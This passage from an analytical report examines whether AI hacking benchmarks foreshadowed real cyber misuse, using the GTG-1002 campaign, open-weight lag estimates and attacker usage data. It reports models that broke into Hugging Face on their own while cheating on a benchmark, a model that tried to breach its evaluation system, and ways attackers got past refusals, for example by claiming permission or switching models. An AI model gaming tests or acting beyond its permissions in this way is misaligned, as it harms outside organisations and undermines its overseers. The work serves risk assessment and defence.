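Finally, a researcher can date the milestone by the model that the attackers used or by the best model anywhere. Using the attackers' model better tests whether a benchmark measures something they needed. Using the best model is more useful for early warning, because nobody knows in advance which model attackers will choose, but attackers may not have access to it. Even with only two options for each choice, a researcher can calculate 16 lead times.

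### GTG-1002 as an example

Logan Graham of Anthropic said in a written statement for the December 2025 congressional hearing that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Detection came in mid-September, so that activity probably began in the first half of the month. The operators must have built their scaffold earlier, but nobody has published a date for that work.

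Anthropic did not name the model inside Claude Code. The main candidates are Claude Sonnet 3.7 (released in February 2025), Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May), and Opus 4.1 (August). Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, too late for the start of the campaign.

These models' scores on Cybench, the set of 40 competition puzzles, are only roughly comparable because the models were given different numbers of attempts. Sonnet 3.7 solved 35.9% of the tasks in ten attempts, according to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025). Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each solved 22 of 39, or 56%, but they were given 30 attempts, according to their system card (the safety document that accompanies a release). Some of the apparent improvement may come from the extra attempts. Opus 4.1 did worse with ten attempts than Sonnet 4.5 did with one.

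The table gives lead times in whole months, counted to 1 September, the earliest likely start of the campaign, and to 13 November, when Anthropic disclosed it.

| Milestone | Could the attackers have used the model? | Months to start | Months to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 released, 36% on Cybench (February 2025) | Yes | +6 | +9 |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 released, 56% on Cybench (May 2025) | Yes | +3 | +6 |
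| General models attack test networks with a special toolkit (June 2025) | Probably | +2 or +3 | +5 |
| Opus 4.1 released (August 2025) | Yes | +1 | +3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 released, 76.5% on Cybench (September 2025) | No | −1 | +1 |
| Best Cybench score reaches 82% (November 2025) | No | −2 or −3 | 0 |
| First completion of The Last Ones (April 2026) | No | −7 | −5 |

Whether Sonnet 4.5's benchmark score came before the attack depends on how the attack is dated. A researcher who used the date the attack was disclosed would count the score as an early warning, but the attack began before the model was available.

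In the campaign, Claude attacked networks of many machines with a scaffold's help, so the most relevant milestones are tests of that ability. In the May system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had solved two of four small network challenges, the first time a Claude model had solved one unassisted. With a specialised attack scaffold called Incalmo, Opus 4 also generally outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. In June, Anthropic reported that general-purpose models could succeed in multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines if they had a special toolkit. These results came about three months before the misuse, and the attackers could have used Opus 4 itself.

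Anthropic concluded from its May tests, however, that the new models did not have "catastrophically risky" hacking abilities. GTG-1002 was not a catastrophe, so that judgement may well have been correct. But anyone who relied on that judgement rather than the test scores would have had little reason to expect a campaign against 30 organisations that autumn.

The negative lead times reflect a mismatch between a test of AI working alone and an attack by AI and people together, and don't show that the attackers outran the benchmarks. In July, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reported that Claude 4 had trouble keeping to a long plan when unexpected obstacles came up. In GTG-1002, the operators' own software kept track of the plan and people approved the major steps, so the attack required less of the model than AISI's range, The Last Ones, which a model had to complete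 by itself.

The same calculation for GTG-2002, the extortion operation of June or July 2025, gives a lead time of up to about two months if the attacker used Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, and up to about five months if they used Sonnet 3.7. In both 2025 cases the benchmark milestone came before the misuse, as expected, but two cases from one company can't establish a typical interval. Not knowing which model each attacker used also makes the interval uncertain by as much as its own length.

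### When companies said that thresholds were near

AI developers' announcements provide a second set of dates to compare with the intrusions. If capability thresholds work as early warnings, announcements that a model has reached or is approaching one should come before serious misuse begins.

| Date | Company and model | Announcement | Compared with the two 2025 intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reached the alert threshold for "Cyber Uplift 1", but not the level itself | Before |
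| November 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below "High", but future models expected to reach it soon | After |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | First model treated as "High" | After |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Could no longer rule out "Critical" capability | After |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | First model to reach "Critical" | After |

Google's warning is the only one in the table that came before the misuse. Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, that its models might reach the first cyber uplift level "in the foreseeable future". A model at that level gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. In response, Google planned more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. GTG-1002 began nearly four months after the update.

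Google designed the alert to come early by setting the threshold well below the corresponding capability level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google can then assume that no model will reach the level before the next round of tests. A later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold but not the level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google's alert was a sensible precaution, but an alert that comes early and stays in force will precede most incidents, so the order of events is only weak evidence that it predicted the 2025 attacks. Those attacks also used another company's model.

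OpenAI's announcements came too late to warn of those attacks. In the *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (November 2025), OpenAI expected models to cross its High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". It first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026, about five months after GTG-1002 began and almost three months after Anthropic disclosed it. Even then, OpenAI wrote in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) that it lacked definitive evidence and was acting because it couldn't rule the capability out. The date therefore marks when OpenAI stopped being confident that its models were below the threshold, which may differ from when they crossed it.

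Anthropic, whose model the attackers used, had no milestone to announce because its policy at the time set no formal cyber threshold at any safety level. The company said instead that the subject needed ongoing assessment. The May system card described the abilities that would concern the company, but a model that reached them would not have automatically triggered stronger safeguards.

The thresholds also tend to describe different attacks from the ones that came first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares its members' policies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Most of the policies focus on models that help people with little skill, discover unknown flaws, or run attacks from start to finish without human involvement. They generally set no threshold for help to highly skilled groups. GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group, used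 mostly familiar open-source tools and kept people in charge of the main decisions, so a model could have given it substantial help without crossing most of these thresholds.

Companies had reserved their thresholds for something worse than the kind of campaign that Anthropic found, which partly excuses the late announcements. It also means that a company's models may be good enough for such a campaign even if it hasn't declared a threshold crossed.

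### The hindsight problem

Evaluators published dozens of hacking results between 2024 and 2026, so almost any attack came shortly after one. Even if 24 milestones had fallen at random over three years, the chance that none fell in the six months before a given attack would be (5/6)²⁴, or about 1%. At least one milestone would therefore precede the attack by six months or less about 99% of the time.

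A prediction published before an attack is better evidence, because its author can't pick the milestone to fit the attack. The best-known candidate is Anthropic's statement that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity. Anthropic opened its 13 November disclosure of the GTG-1002 campaign by saying it had "recently argued" this, and added that evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. A reader could easily take the statement for a forecast that the campaign then confirmed.

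Anthropic already knew about the campaign when it published the statement on 3 October 2025. It had detected the campaign about two and a half weeks earlier and had probably finished its ten-day investigation about a week before publication. It disclosed the campaign publicly only after the statement.

Anthropic's statement can't serve as independent proof that benchmarks predict misuse, because it was based partly on past misuse. The company relied on hacking tests and a competition in which AI systems searched real software for flaws, but also on misuse it had already found, including the summer's extortion operation. It mentioned a separate espionage case involving telecommunications as well.

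The doubling has a similar weakness. It appears to refer to the rise in Cybench scores from 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7 to 76.5% for Sonnet 4.5, with ten attempts in both cases. Sonnet 4.5 came out after Anthropic had detected the attack, so an outsider could not have calculated the figure in early September. The statement has still held up well as an assessment of what was happening in October 2025.

Anthropic published some relevant warnings before the campaign. On 15 July it described models as "advancing toward human-level cyber offense capabilities in some scenarios" and called the period crucial for AI and cybersecurity. This was two months before the campaign was detected in September, though the extortion operation had probably already begun. The warning was about capability and included no prediction of who would use it or when.

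The May system card came closer to describing the actual attack. One danger Anthropic wanted to test for was AI that let elite attackers run many more operations in parallel, possibly with an expert-designed scaffold. GTG-1002 worked in much the same way, with several instances of Claude attacking different targets at once. Anthropic had identified the mechanism at least three months in advance. But its scenario was about economically catastrophic attacks, and it gave no probability or date for them and reported no score at which it expected them to start.

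Anthropic seems to have been surprised by the timing. In November it wrote that it had predicted further progress, but that the speed of the change, at scale, stood out. This suggests that it had not learned from its benchmarks even roughly when to expect a campaign like this one.

Forecasting surveys could have provided a cleaner test, but the questions considered here covered benchmark scores and harm separately. The survey that Epoch AI analysed included a question about the Cybench score, but even an accurate forecast of that score would not show whether attacks would follow. Other surveys included questions about harm that did not make the answer depend on a benchmark, such as the RAND question on a disruptive state attack, which resolved "no" in 2026.

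A useful forecast would need to link a benchmark milestone to later misuse. For example, someone could have predicted in April 2026 that, within six months of a model first completing The Last Ones, an AI agent would carry out most of an intrusion affecting at least ten organisations. That forecast would probably have come true, given the cases that Anthropic and Microsoft later reported. But it would have been weak evidence that the benchmark tracks misuse, because GTG-1002 had come close to meeting the description in 2025, before the milestone. Once such attacks happen regularly, a prediction of another one comes true whether or not the benchmark matters. The fair test is whether forecasters who know the recent rate of attacks predict better when they also have the benchmark scores.

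### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI reported on 21 July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. Nobody had directed the models to attack Hugging Face, so the incident is evidence of capability, not of human misuse.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the next day, argues that people should have expected models to be capable of such an intrusion. The intrusion depended on at least three previously unknown flaws across the two companies' systems. In Irregular's FrontierCyber test, GPT-5.6 Sol had already found several unknown flaws in real products. AISI had found that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network, a task it estimated would take human experts several working days. Results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym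 and CyScenarioBench supported the same conclusion. On Epoch AI's combined index, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Mythos models were far above the earlier trend.

The argument about capability is convincing. The tests measured the same abilities that the intrusion required, including chaining exploits to gain greater access, and in one case they were run on the same model that was involved. There was also no gap between having a capable model and an attacker deciding to use it. The incident is therefore unusually direct evidence that performance in simulated networks carries over to real ones.

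It is less clear that the benchmarks foreshadowed the event itself. Epoch AI wrote its analysis a day after the disclosure and acknowledges that the exact details would have been hard to predict. The unreleased model had no public scores, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the success came from abilities published tests had already revealed.

Hacking scores also don't measure whether a model will attack someone without being told to. The closest precedent Epoch AI gives is an AISI test in which a model was accidentally given an impossible task and tried to get into the evaluation system, setting off a security alert. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, that episode was better evidence of how the models were likely to behave than another point on Cybench would have been.

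OpenAI's threshold announcements again came after the event. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and in August it said it could no longer rule out Critical capability. On 3 September, it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. About six weeks before that announcement, in the July intrusion, models under OpenAI's control had found and exploited unknown flaws without human guidance, though against only two companies' systems. The unreleased model may already have been at or near the Critical level by then.

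Epoch AI also expects many more real attacks at least as sophisticated as this one if this level of capability becomes widely available or if AI systems act on their own again, but it gives no number or deadline. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, some would match Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, between August and November. But Epoch AI cautions that the usual delay may not apply, because Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the earlier trend.

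### Misuse that came before strong hacking scores

Some misuse came before the milestones. Criminals could use ChatGPT to write phishing messages from November 2022, and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that five state-linked groups had used its models. The best Cybench score at around that time was 10%. If any AI-assisted attack counts as misuse and the milestone is 50% on Cybench, misuse came at least a year before the milestone.

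Company testimony fits this order. At the December 2025 hearing, Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, said that until recently government-backed attackers had used generative AI mainly for common tasks such as troubleshooting, research and writing content. Graham told the same hearing that two years earlier, models largely could not complete even most basic hacking tasks. State hackers were therefore already getting some use out of AI when it was still poor at hacking.

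The obvious explanation is that these attackers needed skills that hacking benchmarks don't measure. A model that can't solve a CTF puzzle may still write a good email, explain an error message or translate a document. Even the LAMEHUG malware of July 2025 used its model only to generate routine commands. If so, hacking benchmarks are relevant to AI-executed intrusions but much less relevant to AI-assisted ones. The tracker of AI hacking incidents supports this distinction, since it lists no case of AI doing attack work before 2025, when scores rose steeply.

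The explanation is reasonable, but it needs conditions, because otherwise a researcher could rescue any failed prediction by deciding afterwards that the benchmark measured the wrong skill. The researcher would have to say beforehand which attacks each benchmark is supposed to predict. A researcher who linked network benchmarks only to AI-executed intrusions could fairly exclude the early phishing cases, but would also have to exclude later phishing cases that fit the prediction.

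Within 2025, the benchmark gains and the misuse were also closer in time than the yearly figures suggest. The extortion operation and GTG-1002 both happened while scores on Irregular's hardest private tasks were climbing. Irregular treats GTG-1002 as consistent with its results, since the campaign showed models giving useful tactical help while people checked their output and made the key decisions. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't show that the results predicted the campaign. Without more precise test dates, nobody can tell whether models passed a given score on those tasks, such as 30%, before or after the attackers began.

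### Strong scores without known misuse

The opposite kind of counterexample is a milestone that no known cyber misuse has followed. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, and it and its successors set records on several other tests. By the end of August, Anthropic had found no malicious hacking with any Mythos or Fable model. The one misuse case involving these models was illicit distillation, which means training another model on their outputs without permission.

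Mythos 5 was one of three Claude models that broke into real organisations during testing, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Restrictions on who can use these models, and for what, probably explain much of the difference between what they did in testing and what Anthropic found among its users.

Cybench scores alone would not have shown that difference. *Section 3*, an online summary of Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model scored 100% on the 35 Cybench tasks Anthropic ran, as did Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.5 scored 89%. Anthropic found attackers using Opus models during the same period but did not say which versions. If Opus 4.6 was one of them, two models with identical scores had very different records of misuse. That would violate Prentice's condition for a surrogate, under which equal scores should mean equal harm.

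Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, so it could have missed a careful attacker. The finding still matters for lead times, because they should include milestones that no incident has yet followed, where the lead time is still growing. For example, the lead time for malicious use of a Mythos model, counted from April, had reached at least four months by the end of August.

Leaving out milestones that no misuse has followed yet makes misuse seem to arrive sooner than it does. Suppose incidents followed two milestones after three and five months, while a third milestone had gone 12 months without one. The first two gaps average four months, but the average for all three must be more than six and a half. A forecaster who took the three months between Opus 4 and GTG-1002 as typical would have expected the first malicious use of Mythos Preview by July 2026, but Anthropic had found none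 by the end of August.

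## What stands between capability and misuse

When Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in April 2026, few criminals could have used it on a real one. Even attackers who have a capable model may not want to use it, or may need help with something that no benchmark tests.

### Access and the open-weight lag

OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that its most capable models have safeguards that detect and block some requests, such as those for malware. Most attackers therefore have to use weaker closed models or open-weight ones, and the malicious hacking that Anthropic reported in September 2026 is consistent with this.

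Restrictions lose much of their value once someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. AISI calls the time before this happens "preparation time", because defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Its July estimate of 4 to 7 months came from testing GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on narrow hacking tasks, but on cyber ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also compares the model's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, which is consistent with the shorter figure.

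Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that it matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's combined hacking index. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months as of May. Open-weight developers may be further behind in hacking than in other areas, though the two figures come from different months and different models.

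*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post for Anthropic, treats GLM-5.3 as having caught up with Mythos Preview, which was then about five months old. This seems to conflict with the Epoch AI estimate, since six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. But Anthropic claims that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, whereas the index depends on how often a model succeeds, and a model may manage something occasionally long before it can do it reliably.

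*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three or four months after Mythos Preview first did so. But it averaged only 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, it did not reach the final stage, running code of its choice, in any of 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in 20 on average.

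| Basis of comparison | Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First completion of The Last Ones (UK AISI and CAISI) | Kimi K3 | Mythos Preview | 3 or 4 months |
| Narrow tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Several hacking tests (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Ability to build complete exploits (Fasano and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | About 5 months |
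| Combined index (Lee and Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models | 6–7 months |
| Cyber ranges (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The shorter estimates are more useful for early warning, because an attacker who can afford many failed attempts needs only an occasional success. Attempts are also getting cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both Chinese models.

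Safeguards on an open-weight model do little to lengthen the lag between capability and misuse. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic then got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was testing a competitor's product. But better safeguards might not have helped much, because anyone with a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

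Even a few months of restricted access can be valuable to defenders, so Uren (2026) went too far in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight progress undercut the case for restricting access. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. How much safer this made anyone depends on how many of the flaws software makers repaired and how quickly users installed the repairs. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that this last step is a weak point, because GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

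### When a warning prevents what it predicts

A warning can look wrong because it led to safeguards. Suppose evaluators predict 100 serious intrusions if a company releases a model freely. The company restricts the model instead, which prevents 95 of them, and five occur. Anyone who compares the forecast with the outcome will think the evaluators exaggerated twentyfold. But five intrusions would also have occurred if the evaluators had exaggerated that much and the restrictions had prevented none.

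In April, one podcast host predicted "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought GLM-5.3 offered a test of such warnings. In early autumn he wrote that it had crossed the same capability threshold and had been freely available for over a month, with little public evidence of change. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April.

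GLM-5.3 is a better test than any restricted model because attackers could use it. But it arrived after defenders had spent months looking for flaws with Mythos Preview's help. Its record is therefore evidence about release after a head start, while the April warnings were about release without one. A month is also too short to judge the effects, because companies often take longer than that to disclose an intrusion.

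Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #84*, describe a wave of severe vulnerabilities and incidents in October that led some experts to call the month "Black October", and say AI played a significant role in many of them. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word. The October wave doesn't prove the April warnings right, because much of it consisted of newly disclosed flaws, and defenders using AI would also have produced such disclosures.

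Evaluators could avoid some of this confusion by making two forecasts, one for free release and one for restricted access. Only the forecast that matched the model's actual access rules could be checked against events. But comparing how much attackers misused two models with similar scores and different access rules would give some evidence about the other forecast.

### Attackers' costs and habits

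A standard risk assessment identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in 2025 that a hacking benchmark identifies a hazard but covers only part of the frequency estimate, because it doesn't measure whether attackers would find the ability worth using. It doesn't cover damage at all.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 requests of the kind a working hacker might make to a chat assistant, phrased them to sound neutral, and gave them to three leading models of the time. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests and gave correct answers to between 33% and 55%. The researchers rated the risk as only moderate. The help sped up people who already knew what they were doing, but it didn't let them attack many more targets or let complete novices carry out an attack from start to finish.

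That judgement was sensible for the assistants of early 2025. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also described what would change it, including a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training and freely available tools that automate the work after a break-in. By autumn 2026, GLM-5.3 and ready-made attack frameworks such as ARTEX gave attackers something close to both.

In their phishing example, reported attacks did not jump after ChatGPT came out. The second *International AI Safety Report* later judged that AI very likely added to phishing and deepfakes between 2024 and 2025. This makes slow adoption a more plausible explanation for the earlier figures than scammers having no use for fluent writing. A test of email writing would therefore have been a poor guide to when harm would appear, because the skill was widely available about two years before its effect became noticeable. But the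 judgement combines phishing with deepfakes, so it doesn't establish how much AI added to phishing alone.

Criminals' incentives may explain why high exploitation scores have not led to widespread AI-made zero-days. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, points out that most attackers want easy money. Years-old flaws still get them into plenty of systems, so they have little reason to ask a model for new ones. In September he had seen little evidence that AI-made zero-days were becoming the norm.

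The same reasoning implies that criminals will adopt AI quickly if it can do the whole job, because that would be easier still. Reports from the autumn support this prediction. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters". *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports Google's finding that state-backed groups and criminals increasingly use AI across their operations.

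The disagreement over benchmarks is partly about whether attackers have a bottleneck, a single step that limits how much they can do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suspect that phishers had one. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task limits most cybercriminals, but that private AI agents could transform cybercrime by helping with many tasks at once. Suppose a group spends 10% of its time building exploits. A model that built them instantly would let the group carry out only 11% more attacks. A model that halved the time for every step would double the number of attacks, even if it were mediocre at exploits. An exploitation benchmark would still rank the first model higher.

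### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the most detailed figures on what attackers want from AI. It covers 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and Guru and colleagues chose these because they had enough detail to match each user's activity to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The matching produced 13,873 observations.

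| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Any technique for avoiding defences | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | 6.5% |

These are shares of all the accounts, and many of their users may never have got into a network. If only one in five did, the 54 who used AI to move around inside would be about a third of those who had the chance, so the low figure doesn't mean that AI is of little use at that stage. The sample also overrepresents activity that is easy to recognise and describe, which may inflate malware's share.

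The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added these parts instead of multiplying them, so an account with no known victim could still score high if the model had helped build something dangerous. The score ranks cases by how worrying they are, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, and it can't measure uplift without a comparison group.

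The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic's chance of catching a riskier account, relative to its chance of catching a low-risk one, had become about two and a half times as high. That would be a large change in six months, but it is possible because the company was working to detect these users.

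Between the two halves, searching for user accounts inside a compromised system rose 8.9%, while phishing fell 8.6%. More detailed recording by investigators probably doesn't explain this shift, because it should have raised the number of techniques found per account, and the median was 16 in both halves. The figures fit a real move towards later stages of attacks, but a company that got better at spotting live intrusions would see the same pattern.

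The 54 accounts that used AI to move through networks had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues call this use of AI the strongest marker of a high-risk user. The higher average may partly result from their scoring method, which gives the most weight to techniques like this one.

Technical skill was a much weaker marker. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now performs difficult steps for less skilled people. However, all 832 users had done enough to attract a ban and leave a detailed record. Leaving out people who tried and failed would tend to make skill look less important than it is.

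### Google's cases and Talos's logs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, involving over 20 countries. Many were modest requests, such as researching a published flaw or making a fraudulent business email more persuasive, and the attempts did not necessarily lead to attacks. The team sorted common attacks into seven types, then used breach records and expert estimates to find the steps that require the most resources from attackers. It chose 50 private hacking tasks to test AI on those steps.

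Gemini 2.0 Flash, tested in early 2025, solved 11 of the 50 challenges. Its success rate was highest on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, at 40%. It was 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) points out that existing tests often overlook operational security.

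Models had earlier been better at evasion than at exploitation, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was far better at exploitation on Irregular's private tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but exploitation has clearly improved far more. Exploitation scores would have understated what models could offer an attacker in 2025, but now they may overstate it, at least against a target with good monitoring.

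*Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) provides a more direct view of attackers' work. It analyses prompt logs, the records of what users typed into AI tools, which Cisco's Talos unit recovered from attackers' own computers. The logs came from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so they aren't limited to one company's customers. But they overrepresent careless attackers, because careful ones would have deleted their logs.

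Talos found three main uses: writing malware, scaling up criminal operations, and searching for vulnerabilities. The malware use fits Anthropic's finding that two-thirds of its banned users wanted help with malware. Searching for vulnerabilities is the closest to what exploitation benchmarks measure, but it included people hunting for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reporting flaws.

Talos and Anthropic seem to disagree about the role of skill. Biasini writes that an attacker's existing ability largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices produced malware that technically worked but did little, and they couldn't improve it, while experts built sophisticated tools. The companies probably disagree because they measured different things. Anthropic can give a high risk score to a novice who gets a model to write ransomware, based on the request and its potential impact,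 even if the program is poor. Talos looked at the finished program, which is a closer measure of harm.

Judging by the logs, safeguards on ordinary models also seem to have stopped few people. Most attackers simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. One attacker whose model refused switched to an uncensored model, which complied. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models, but they ran controlled tests in September, after Talos had published its findings in early August. Records of real attackers are better evidence of how well access controls worked in the first half of 2026.

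### Benchmarked skills and the role of scaffolds

Attackers use AI most for writing malware and avoiding detection, and benchmarks cover both thinly. Benchmarks cover exploitation best. It appears in Talos's logs and in several of the 2026 intrusions, but many attackers can get in without it. Few attackers use AI to move through networks, the skill that cyber ranges test, but those who do are among the most worrying. Ranges are therefore probably the best available guide to severe misuse. Typical misuse is harder to judge, because no widely used benchmark is a good guide to it.

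A list of skills also leaves out how attackers combine them. GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign, used 30 techniques, no more than several of the low-risk accounts in Anthropic's study did, but it received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute the score mainly to the campaign's scaffold, which let Claude link the stages of an attack and act on what it found.

A scaffold can make a large difference even if the model stays the same. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, so its chance of completing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A scaffold that detects each failure and retries once raises the success rate per step to 99%, and the chance of completing the attack to about 90%. A test of the model alone on single steps would give 90% in either case. The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first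 and that a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone, so active defenders would reduce the benefit.

Scaffolds may also shorten the open-weight lag. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. An attacker's scaffold can keep track of the plan, as GTG-1002's did, but it can't do much about missing skill. If planning was the problem, a good scaffold might put GLM-5.2 closer to four months behind than seven.

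Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that evaluations should measure the whole system, meaning the model with its scaffold, tools and degree of autonomy, and that testing models alone "materially understates the risk". The company is a defence contractor calling for more spending on AI offence and defence, but it is probably right on this point. Building a good scaffold used to take considerable skill, which limited the advantage to groups like GTG-1002. Now that anyone can download an attack framework, misuse of a model can increase long after its release even if its benchmark scores stay the same.

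## Models that convert benchmark scores into risk estimates

Some researchers have tried to calculate how much harm a given test score implies, instead of inferring the link from the order of events. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, each covering one kind of attack. They then estimated how much the yearly losses would grow if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task. All nine use the same formula:

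expected yearly loss = actors × attempts per actor per year × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × loss per successful attack

Each p is the probability that the attacker completes one step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The probabilities multiply because an attack succeeds only if every step does.

### Why the same gain can matter a lot or hardly at all

Suppose an attack has five steps with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6. Their product is 0.065, so about one attempt in 15 succeeds. If 50 groups each make 40 attempts a year and a success costs the victim $500,000, the expected loss is about $65 million a year. If AI makes the first step certain to succeed, the expected loss rises by 11%, to $72 million. If AI instead raises the third step's probability of success to 0.6, the expected loss doubles, to $130 million.

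The third step gained more percentage points in that comparison, but improving a weak step increases the loss more even when the gains are equal. Adding ten points to the first step increases the loss by 11%, while adding ten points to the third increases it by 33%. Better exploit-building does little for a group that already gets in 90% of the time. A benchmark score can't show how much an improvement would increase the loss, because it doesn't measure how well attackers already did the step.

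AI help with one route of attack does little for attackers who have another reliable way in. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probabilities of steps that an attacker must complete, but uses a different formula where any of several routes will do. If two independent routes work with probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). If stolen passwords work 80% of the time, AI that doubles the success rate of exploits from 20% to 40% raises the chance of getting in only from 84% to 88%.

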